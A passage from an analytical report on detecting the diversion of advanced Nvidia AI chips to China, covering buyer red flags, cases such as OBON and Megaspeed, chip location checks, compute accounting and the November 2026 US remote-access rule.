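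A buyer's age alone is a weak test. One red flag covers customers who received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another covers customers who did but have bought far more since. Together they cover almost every AI company that has grown. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so the start-ups that followed it are all young by this measure. Honest and dishonest buyers are therefore about equally likely to be flagged, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation, but when an old group creates a subsidiary, often only the legal entity is new. A mismatch between the order and the buyer's line of business is a more useful sign because it is less common among honest companies.

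To check the source of the money, the seller needs bank records, loan agreements and the names of investors. In the ALX case, about $1 million came from a company in China that was not among the listed recipients of the chips. One defendant in the Texas smuggling case, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. However, a company's equipment is often paid for by a parent company, a bank, a leasing company or a customer who wants to reserve capacity. These arrangements normally have a contract that connects the payer to the equipment, and an honest buyer should be able to produce it.

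### Space, power and customers

BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre where the chips will run, confirming that the buyer may operate there and that the site has enough power, cooling and floor space. It recommends checking the statement through a site visit or an independent auditor, and looking more closely at any site that can run at least 10 megawatts of servers containing such chips. The imaginary order of 8,000 H100s would just reach that level. These servers usually hold eight chips and draw about 10 kilowatts each, so the order comes to 1,000 servers and about 10 megawatts.

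The lease and the grid connection agreement support the statement, along with the date the power will arrive. Construction delays, which happen even to Microsoft, can cause an honest buyer to fail this check. A dishonest buyer can sometimes pass if the operator is careless or has promised the same power to two tenants, so the seller should ask whether the capacity is reserved for this buyer alone.

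Signed contracts and deposits are the best evidence that a cloud company buying chips has customers of its own. BIS treats it as a red flag if a cloud company can't affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. A legitimate new company may have no customers yet, or may have promised to keep their names confidential.

A buyer's paying customer can also raise doubts about an order. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits for $120 million. Agencia is a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky, and its net income in 2025 was $609,000. CBS News found that since Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman, Agencia has committed to data-centre deals worth between $488 million and $598 million, at least 800 times that income.

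Agencia did not respond to CBS News. It had announced in February that it was considering data centres as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky, and small listed companies do move into booming industries. The lease shows that RiCloud has a customer, but the seller would still want to know who is lending Agencia the money and who will rent the servers from it. The power threshold would not flag this order, since 300 such servers need only four or five megawatts.

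The last check uses trade statistics, grid data and industry surveys to compare a country's chip imports with the data centres available to house them. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Daniel Remler, formerly head of AI policy at the State Department, complained that he had never had a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. But serving Chinese customers from Southeast Asia was lawful for years, as the leases in Johor show. Even when a country does import more chips than its data centres can hold, the comparison doesn't identify the buyer responsible. It works best when a single order is large enough to stand out in the national figures.

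### The OBON order

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false records presented the company as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

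All of this is alleged. The co-founder denies the charges, but the alleged broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 in a deal with prosecutors, CBS News reports. The authorities have not accused Super Micro itself, according to Fortune (2026).

The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and said some of the servers went to Alibaba. Reuters could not reach OBON. Alibaba told Reuters it has no ties to OBON or Super Micro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*).

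Could a power check have exposed the order? One can estimate the electricity OBON needed from the money it spent:

servers = total spending ÷ price per server

chips = servers × 8

power = servers × power per server

The servers contained H200 and B200 chips, in proportions that prosecutors have not published. The low price is the $220,000 that a Californian reseller allegedly paid for each of 100 H100 servers in a separate smuggling case. The high price is the $489,000 that Chinese distributors were asking in 2025 for a B200 unit, which was the size of a large suitcase and presumably held eight chips. The Financial Times put that at about 50% above the American price, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, which implies roughly $326,000 in the United States. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip systems at about 10 kilowatts for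 the H200 and 14 for the B200. The last column adds an assumed 30% for cooling and electrical losses.

| Assumed server | Servers | Chips | Power for the servers | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 at $220,000 | 11,400 | 91,000 | 114 MW | 148 MW |
| B200 at $326,000 | 7,700 | 61,000 | 107 MW | 140 MW |
| B200 at $489,000 | 5,100 | 41,000 | 72 MW | 93 MW |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high, because it uses the price of an older H100 server, and an H200 server costs more. The estimates still fall on both sides of the figure of about 100 megawatts that US officials gave Bloomberg. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. If the total was 300 megawatts, OBON needed between a third and a half of it. Even if every server had cost twice the highest price in the table, the site would have needed more than 45 megawatts.

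Super Micro knew the real prices and models, so its staff could have done this calculation in a few minutes without using ranges. They would have needed to keep a running total, because the first orders in 2024 would have required much less space than the whole purchase. By the spring of 2025, a single batch of servers worth $510 million needed 15 to 23 megawatts before cooling, above the level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. But BIS published that advice on 13 May 2025, when the shipments were almost over.

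These checks also depend on the seller wanting to know the answer. One of the accused sat on Super Micro's board, and prosecutors say he and the others deceived the company's compliance team. An insider can more easily supply a false end-user statement than 100 megawatts of electricity, and a compliance officer can ask the utility or the data-centre operator about the power directly.

### Ordering before there is a building

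Nvidia disputes that OBON's lack of space should have been a warning. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, and called servers "financeable assets that help startups secure capital and infrastructure", including data-centre space. This argument has considerable merit, since a lender can take servers as security for a loan and a landlord may prefer a tenant who already has equipment on order. A start-up that waited for its building would join the queue for chips a year or two late. Exports of these chips to Thailand also did not need a US licence when OBON made its purchases.

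When a buyer places its first order, a lack of data center space is weak evidence of diversion, because honest start-ups often lack it too. The evidence becomes stronger if deliveries continue and the buyer still has no space. A company that is passing the servers on has no reason to slow deliveries, but an honest start-up would want to slow them until its building was ready, because it would be paying interest on crated servers that lose value each time Nvidia releases a new chip.

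The financing that Nvidia describes should leave records as well. A lender that accepts servers as security will want their serial numbers, their location and a right to inspect them, and the seller can call the lender to check. A data-centre operator that has reserved space for the buyer will have a signed contract, a deposit and a date. OBON's loan agreements and leases, if it had any, would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than the size of its order. A seller who is still unsure can ship in instalments that match the space available, which is little burden to an honest start-up and leaves a diverter with far fewer servers to pass on.

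### Stockpiles and shortages

Buyers also order more than they can use when they expect to be cut off. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before a new American rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The government issued the rule four days later. It was legal for those companies to act on a rumour about the law, and chip buyers have the same incentive to buy ahead of any new control.

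A surge in chip orders just before a new rule takes effect is weak evidence of intent, because honest and dishonest buyers both have a reason to hurry. The buyer's later behaviour is more informative. A buyer building a lawful stockpile should have the chips insured, be able to say where they are, and name itself as the user. Its orders should fall once the rule is in force. If they continue at the same rate through a newly formed company, stockpiling no longer explains them. Even a lawful stockpile can end up in a covert programme years later, with nothing unusual in the purchase records.

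Buyers also over-order because of shortages. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that server makers often order more Nvidia chips than they need in case demand jumps or production runs into trouble. A cloud company might place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one. The relevant records are cancellations, stock counts and resale invoices. A buyer who was only guarding against a shortage will cancel or sell the surplus when supply recovers, while a diverter will take everything it can get. Resale looks the same at first in both cases, so the seller has to find out who bought the surplus and run the same checks on that buyer.

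### Orders too small to notice

All of this assumes that the purchase is large enough to attract attention. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates smuggling through public records, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutes. That many chips would fit in seven servers and draw about 70 kilowatts, and their total value is about 1/1,500 of what OBON spent. The chips often took up only a few lines in a large order for many products from many vendors.

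The stated purposes were mundane. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, for a communications management system. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, though it had not yet awarded that contract. C4ADS points out that the university has worked for a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that does defence work. Even so, the university may well have wanted the two chips for the terminal.

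The count of 56 is a minimum because, as C4ADS (2026) acknowledged in September, it covers only about six months of government records and the chips named in them. In the same analysis, C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about the price of one server.

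Some of the smallest purchases have the most openly military purposes. In *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, a report for the data company Exovera, Burgiss (2025) reviewed public tenders. In July 2024 the Chinese military's logistics department announced plans to buy servers with four H100s for AI calculations and training large models. In January 2025 it sought an eight-chip H100 server and specified "genuine licensed products". The notices show an intention to buy but don't prove that anyone delivered the chips. Both include the buyer's name, and the first also includes the purpose, but an analyst who looked only for large or secretive orders would have missed both.

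The army could advertise because American law restricts exporting these chips, but Chinese law doesn't prohibit buying them. Kathimerini's *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia* reports that when Reuters found similar tenders in 2024, Nvidia replied that they concerned products exported and widely available before the restrictions. That is believable for an A100, which Nvidia sold in China for about two years before the controls, but much less so for an H100, which had barely gone on sale when the controls began.

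C4ADS found that regional Chinese resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the university purchases. An American server maker could have made every check BIS recommends and still not have prevented these sales, because it had sold the servers to a different customer, perhaps several resales earlier.

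## Checking where chips went and what they run

After a server leaves the seller's warehouse, its buyer can resell it, move it or rent it out. Officials have several workable ways to find out where it is, but far fewer to find out what it is computing.

### Visits and video calls

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer or make enquiries to confirm that exported goods are where, and used as, the buyer declared. For servers, the inspector compares the serial numbers on the machines with those on the invoice, and a sample will usually do. Suppose a buyer received 1,000 servers and has secretly sold 100. An inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines:

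chance that all 30 are still there = 0.9³⁰ = 4%

So the inspector has a 96% chance of noticing that something is missing. If the buyer has sold only ten servers, the chance falls to 26%.

Both figures assume that the buyer has no time to prepare. With a week's notice, it could borrow the missing machines back or remove things it doesn't want inspectors to see. For this reason, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice.

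Visits are also expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving them for high-risk exports because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar thinks that would still be too little. Exporters could do some of the checking, and so could independent auditors if BIS set up a system to accredit them.

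A video call is cheaper. The inspector tells someone at the site where to point the camera and can ask to see a particular serial number without warning. But a dishonest buyer can stage the scene, and Avellar warns that the buyer could now generate the video with AI.

Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a republished New York Times investigation. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one who worked for Nvidia, over the smuggling of 74 Nvidia servers, worth nearly $40 million, to China. The charges are unproven, but they are a good reason for someone other than the seller's staff to do at least some of the inspections.

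### Serial numbers and registries

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and every seller updates it when a chip changes hands. Manufacturers' own records already provide some of this information, as a case in Shanghai showed in November 2026.

A company in China had pledged an Nvidia GB300 rack as security for a bank loan. The rack is a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips that weighs more than 1,500 kg, and shipping it to China requires a US licence. Bloomberg journalists found the serial number in the loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte of Taiwan as the maker (The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Within days, Gigabyte had traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack reached China, and that it requires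 written assurances against diversion (*Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*). The rack was a sample unit, and the contract prohibited resale, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

The trace was quick because the lender had put the serial number in a public filing. Another company at the same data centre listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes them much harder to trace. A registry can identify a machine's last lawful holder, but only after someone finds the machine in the wrong place. It would be more useful if holders also had to show periodically that they still had their chips.

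### Timing a chip's reply

Avellar's third method checks a chip's location without a visit. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

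Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent no more than 5 milliseconds on each leg:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

So the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the routers and the chip itself add delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer has declared a site across the strait in Johor. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away. Jakarta is also within 1,000 km, so the reply doesn't show that the chip is in Johor. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 400 km of that city, which rules out Jakarta.

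The owner can make the chip seem farther away than it is by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Relaying messages through a computer near the landmark would not help, because only the chip has the key. However, somebody who extracted the key could answer from Johor on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. The method therefore depends on the key staying secret even from an owner who has plenty of time to take the chip apart. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. This would widen the limit from 1,000 km to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

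Confirming a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam, and routers can easily add that much delay. The method has plenty of room for error in Malaysia, which is much farther from China.

Chips can't reply while they are in transit or storage, so the method reveals little about them during that time. A missing reply is also hard to interpret. If 1% of 100,000 honestly held chips are switched off for repairs on a given day, 1,000 chips won't reply, and a smuggler's few dozen will look just like them. Avellar suggests using the timing check for everyone and sending an inspector, or asking for a video call, only when something looks wrong.

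Even a perfect result shows only that a particular chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, not who was using it.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

US law does not yet generally require such checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

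The act gives the department a wide choice of methods. According to Rehman, the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 set a deadline of one year after enactment and listed acceptable mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among the options, alongside inspections and location signals. An attestation is a written promise, which a smuggler can sign as easily as an honest buyer. If the department accepted attestations alone, the act would add little to the assurances Gigabyte already had from its Malaysian customer.

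The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. The company will require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool introduced in 2025 that can verify a chip's identity and location for US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections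 after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. The tool's coverage is small compared with the world stock of AI chips, which passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and the requirement applies only to neoclouds. A smuggler would disconnect the software, so it is mainly useful for showing which customers have stopped reporting, provided that someone at Nvidia follows up.

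### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation over possible diversion to China, went through several of these checks. On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement with the official timeline. The New York Times used shipping records to add the later deliveries. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule that blacklisted the company, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* describes the situation at the start of December.

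| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an enquiry after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Department of Justice |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Justice |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview the chief executive. Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Department of Justice |
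| Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Megaspeed receives more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips | The Business Times |
| 17 November 2026 | The two departments confirm a criminal investigation and announce no charges | Department of Justice |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist | Bot Mutiny |
| 1 December 2026 | The investigation continues, with Nvidia as a witness and no certainty of charges | The Straits Times |

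US officials have not publicly shown that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and the six other companies for a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, a standard that doesn't require proof that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Another of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing erroneous and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

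Megaspeed also has links to the Shanghai data centre where the GB300 rack turned up. The company that pledged the rack says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a rendering of the site to describe its largest data centre to investors. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware there. Gigabyte says its Malaysian customer is not among the seven blacklisted companies.

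#### Deliveries after the sales block

The New York Times presents the $800 million in deliveries as evidence that Nvidia sometimes flouted its own block list. At $326,000 to $489,000 per eight-chip Blackwell server, $800 million would buy between 13,000 and 20,000 chips, which would be hard to overlook.

A less damning explanation for part of it may be that server makers didn't know Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, and Reuters found shipping records in which Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from a unit of Gigabyte between 2024 and 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without public notice. A server maker that searched the government's lists for Megaspeed before November 2026 would have found nothing. This explanation excuses the server makers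 more than Nvidia, which knew about its own block and could have told its partners.

Commerce took about 17 months from the site visit to the blacklisting. MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. Megaspeed had known of the enquiry since agents interviewed its chief executive, so the department had little reason to hold back to avoid alerting it, as investigators sometimes do.

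Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, doubts that blacklisting Megaspeed will do much. The Commerce Department did not explicitly apply a rule that extends US controls to goods made abroad, so he thinks the company could still receive foreign-made chips that no other US rule covers (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). The new licence requirement for four Southeast Asian countries should close much of that gap.

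#### Finding the chips but not the user

The departments have not published what the inspectors found in June 2025. If the inspectors visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could have read its records and questioned its staff, but they probably couldn't have counted its chips, since Singapore's prime minister says the chips never entered the country.

If inspectors had also gone to every data centre abroad where Megaspeed kept its equipment and matched every serial number, they would have had strong evidence against smuggling, but they would not have learned who was using the chips. Alibaba rented hardware that Megaspeed owned, an arrangement Washington allowed for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person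 familiar with the deal who said Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and that such prepayments are common in the industry.

Finding the chips in place makes diversion much less likely. But the chips would be there whether they served a Malaysian bank or a company in Hangzhou, so the likelihood ratio between those two users is 1. The $4.2 billion doesn't settle the question of smuggling either, because a Chinese company would have to pay somebody whether it had the chips smuggled in or rented them lawfully.

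### What a cluster is running

To learn what chips are computing, a verifier needs either the holder's cooperation or equipment inside the building. If the holder agrees to declare every job it runs, including the program, the data, the number of chips, and the start and finish times, the verifier still has to catch false or missing declarations.

The easiest evidence to obtain is the log kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips, but the holder controls that software and can edit the log. Editing becomes riskier if the holder sends the verifier a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short string of characters that doesn't reveal the log's contents but won't match if anyone later changes the log. The fingerprint can't expose entries that were false from the start.

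A power meter provides evidence that doesn't come from the log. If a holder has 1,000 servers that each draw 10 kilowatts when busy and, say, 3 kilowatts when idle, and declares that 100 of them are idle, the total should be 9.3 megawatts. A reading of 10 megawatts means that the "idle" servers are working. But the difference is only 7%, and normal variation could hide a smaller one. Power use is also weak evidence of the kind of work being done. A long training run tends to draw power fairly steadily for weeks, while demand for a public chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours, but a holder can obscure these patterns by running both on one site.

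Network traffic better indicates the type of work. Chips that train one large model exchange data constantly, while those answering users' questions mostly work in small groups. If thousands of chips that supposedly run a chatbot are exchanging data as one group, the holder needs to explain why.

The verifier can also repeat some of the declared work. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, runs the declared program on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 such intervals and the developer has lied about 5% of them. Re-running 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false interval, and takes 6% of the computation of the original run. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to accept a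 near match, which leaves some room for cheating. The verifier also needs the model itself, perhaps the developer's most valuable secret, so the repeat has to run on machines that both sides trust.

Re-running can confirm that declared work took place. It can't show that nothing else did, and for that the verifier has to account for all the chips' time. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a fixed supply in a 30-day month:

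100,000 chips × 720 hours = 72 million chip-hours

Suppose declared jobs account for 65 million of these, and repairs and idle time for 4 million. That leaves 3 million unexplained, or about 4%. These hours would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models of 2024, though a gap this small could be mistaken for sloppy bookkeeping. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts the model's full training at about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China.

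A holder could hide the gap by overstating how long its genuine jobs took. Re-running a sample of those jobs would expose this by showing how many chip-hours they need. The accounts also cover only the chips the verifier knows about, so they would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

#### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could combine, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that verifiers would attach to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

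The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, since they need legal protection and safe ways to report more than they need new technology. The hardware is less advanced. Chips can already sign a reply well enough for a location check, but it is much harder to make them report reliably on their own work when an owner with physical access wants to prevent it. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies they describe still have to be built and stress-tested. This is especially true of monitoring devices, which would have to record enough to detect cheating without leaking the owner's models and data.

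Avellar's list of methods that could be working within about a year supports the same conclusion. It includes three ways to check where chips are, but the check on end use only compares the buyer's declaration with public records of the buyer's business. That may expose a property company that claims to train language models, but it would not catch an AI company that trains a different model from the one it declared.

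### Secret projects inside AI companies

Large AI developers are the clearest example of this problem. They announce their chip orders, and anyone can find their data centres on a map, but only insiders know how they divide the chips among projects.

The developer mentioned earlier, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents, could assign 25,000 of them to a project it hides from its regulator or its board. In 90 days the project would use 54 million chip-hours, about 19 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. The company's buildings and electricity bills would look much the same as before.

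An outsider could not reliably detect the hidden project by estimating the company's total computing power and subtracting what its public products and known training runs need. The project uses only 5% of the total, which is well within the margin of error of Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres. Even with a perfect estimate of the total, the outsider would have to guess how much computing power went into failed experiments, which companies seldom discuss.

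Outsiders are more likely to learn of such a project from people. Well-known researchers might stop publishing or move to a team with no stated purpose, or a former employee might mention a model that nobody has announced. These are weak clues, because companies also keep ordinary products secret until launch. An employee's account of managers concealing a project from the board is much stronger evidence.

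Evaluators working inside the companies could see considerably more, because they could read internal documents and question researchers, much as the IAEA's inspectors did in Iraq. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

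How much evaluators would find depends on what they may ask for. If they test only the models the company gives them, they won't see one it is hiding. If they can see records of all chip-hours, a project using 5% of the company's chips should appear either as a job that someone has to explain or as a gap in the records. They would also need to choose their own samples, speak to staff without a manager present, and be free to report a refusal to someone outside the company. Both commitments are voluntary, and other developers may not have made them.

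Evaluators with full access to a developer's own clusters could still miss a project. The developer could rent chips from another company under a subsidiary's name, and the project would not appear in the engineers' logs. The evaluators would have to look for it in the finance department's invoices.

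## Computing power rented through data centres

An invoice for rented computing power names the company that pays, which may not be the company that uses the chips. Suppose a data-centre operator in Johor buys 1,000 eight-chip servers and rents them to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to an AI developer in Hangzhou. The servers stay in Johor and would pass any check on their location, but the developer can use 8,000 chips that it could not have imported without a licence.

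### Why orders from Southeast Asia were ambiguous

Until November 2026, the industry widely thought such arrangements were lawful. BIS had said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 it extended its controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not say whether this covered renting computing capacity to such an entity.

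Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres that sold computing power to China. Smugglers probably took some of the chips too, but the article raises the question of why anyone would smuggle chips when they could apparently sell the same computing power legally. One reason is that a foreign operator knows how much computing power its customer uses and can cut the customer off. A military laboratory might pay a good deal to avoid both.

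In Johor, as mentioned earlier, Chinese companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that people in the industry think about half of Malaysia's 1.4-gigawatt total serves the Chinese market. Both figures cover all data centres, including those that run online shops and social media, so neither shows how many advanced chips Chinese companies use. The Malaysian government doesn't know either. It has never required data centres to name their users, and in late November its trade ministry was still collecting details of Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

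A Malaysian company that ordered 8,000 H100s in 2025, had hardly any local customers and received a large advance payment from China might have been a front for smugglers, or it might have been renting the chips to a Chinese developer. Either explanation would account for the payment and the lack of local customers, so these findings had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question of smuggling. It was more useful to ask whether the company had 10 megawatts of data-centre space ready in Malaysia, since it would need somewhere to run the chips only if it was renting them out.

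The same order would be more suspicious today, because a company now needs a US licence to rent 8,000 chips to a Chinese developer. If it can't produce one, its best innocent explanation for the order no longer holds.

### Checking cloud customers as banks do

In 2023, before the current rule, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to make know-your-customer checks like those that banks make. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They argued that rented computing power is easier to control than chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold, so that ordinary customers would not notice them, and they wanted the government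 to revise the threshold as the technology changed.

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers in January 2024. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of comments by a civil-liberties group, lists the records providers would have had to keep on each foreign customer, including names, payment details, telephone numbers, and the IP address and time of every log-in. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

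In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that a cloud company training models for firms headquartered in China was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). In January 2026, it made customer checks a condition of selling H200-class chips to China. The Chinese recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register notice.

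### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The current rule, which took effect on 19 November, controls rented computing power through chip licensing. Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen group therefore counts as Chinese under the rule.

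The threshold, about 758 H100s, is low:

758 ÷ 8 = 95 servers

95 × 10 kW = about 1 MW

That is a tenth of the size at which BIS advised sellers to look more closely in 2025, and much too small for satellite images to help. It is smaller still with newer chips. The B200 has about 36,000 TPP, according to National Law Review, so 334 of them exceed the threshold and need only about 0.6 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

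Even so, a renter who stays just under the threshold can do serious work. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which a developer with 757 H100s could supply in 3,700 hours, or about five months.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A customer who rents 757 chips for a year gets 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one who rents 8,000 chips for a day gets only 192,000 chip-hours but, on the rule's wording, is far above it. A limit on total chip-hours would better match the size of a training run, but suppliers would find it harder to apply before the rental began.

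The 12 million TPP can be at a single data centre or spread over "linked" ones, which share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether operators must add up the computing power rented by separate customers. Suppose one site rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but together they have 19 million. A cautious operator would apply for a licence, though others could argue that they didn't need one.

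#### Chips that are already installed

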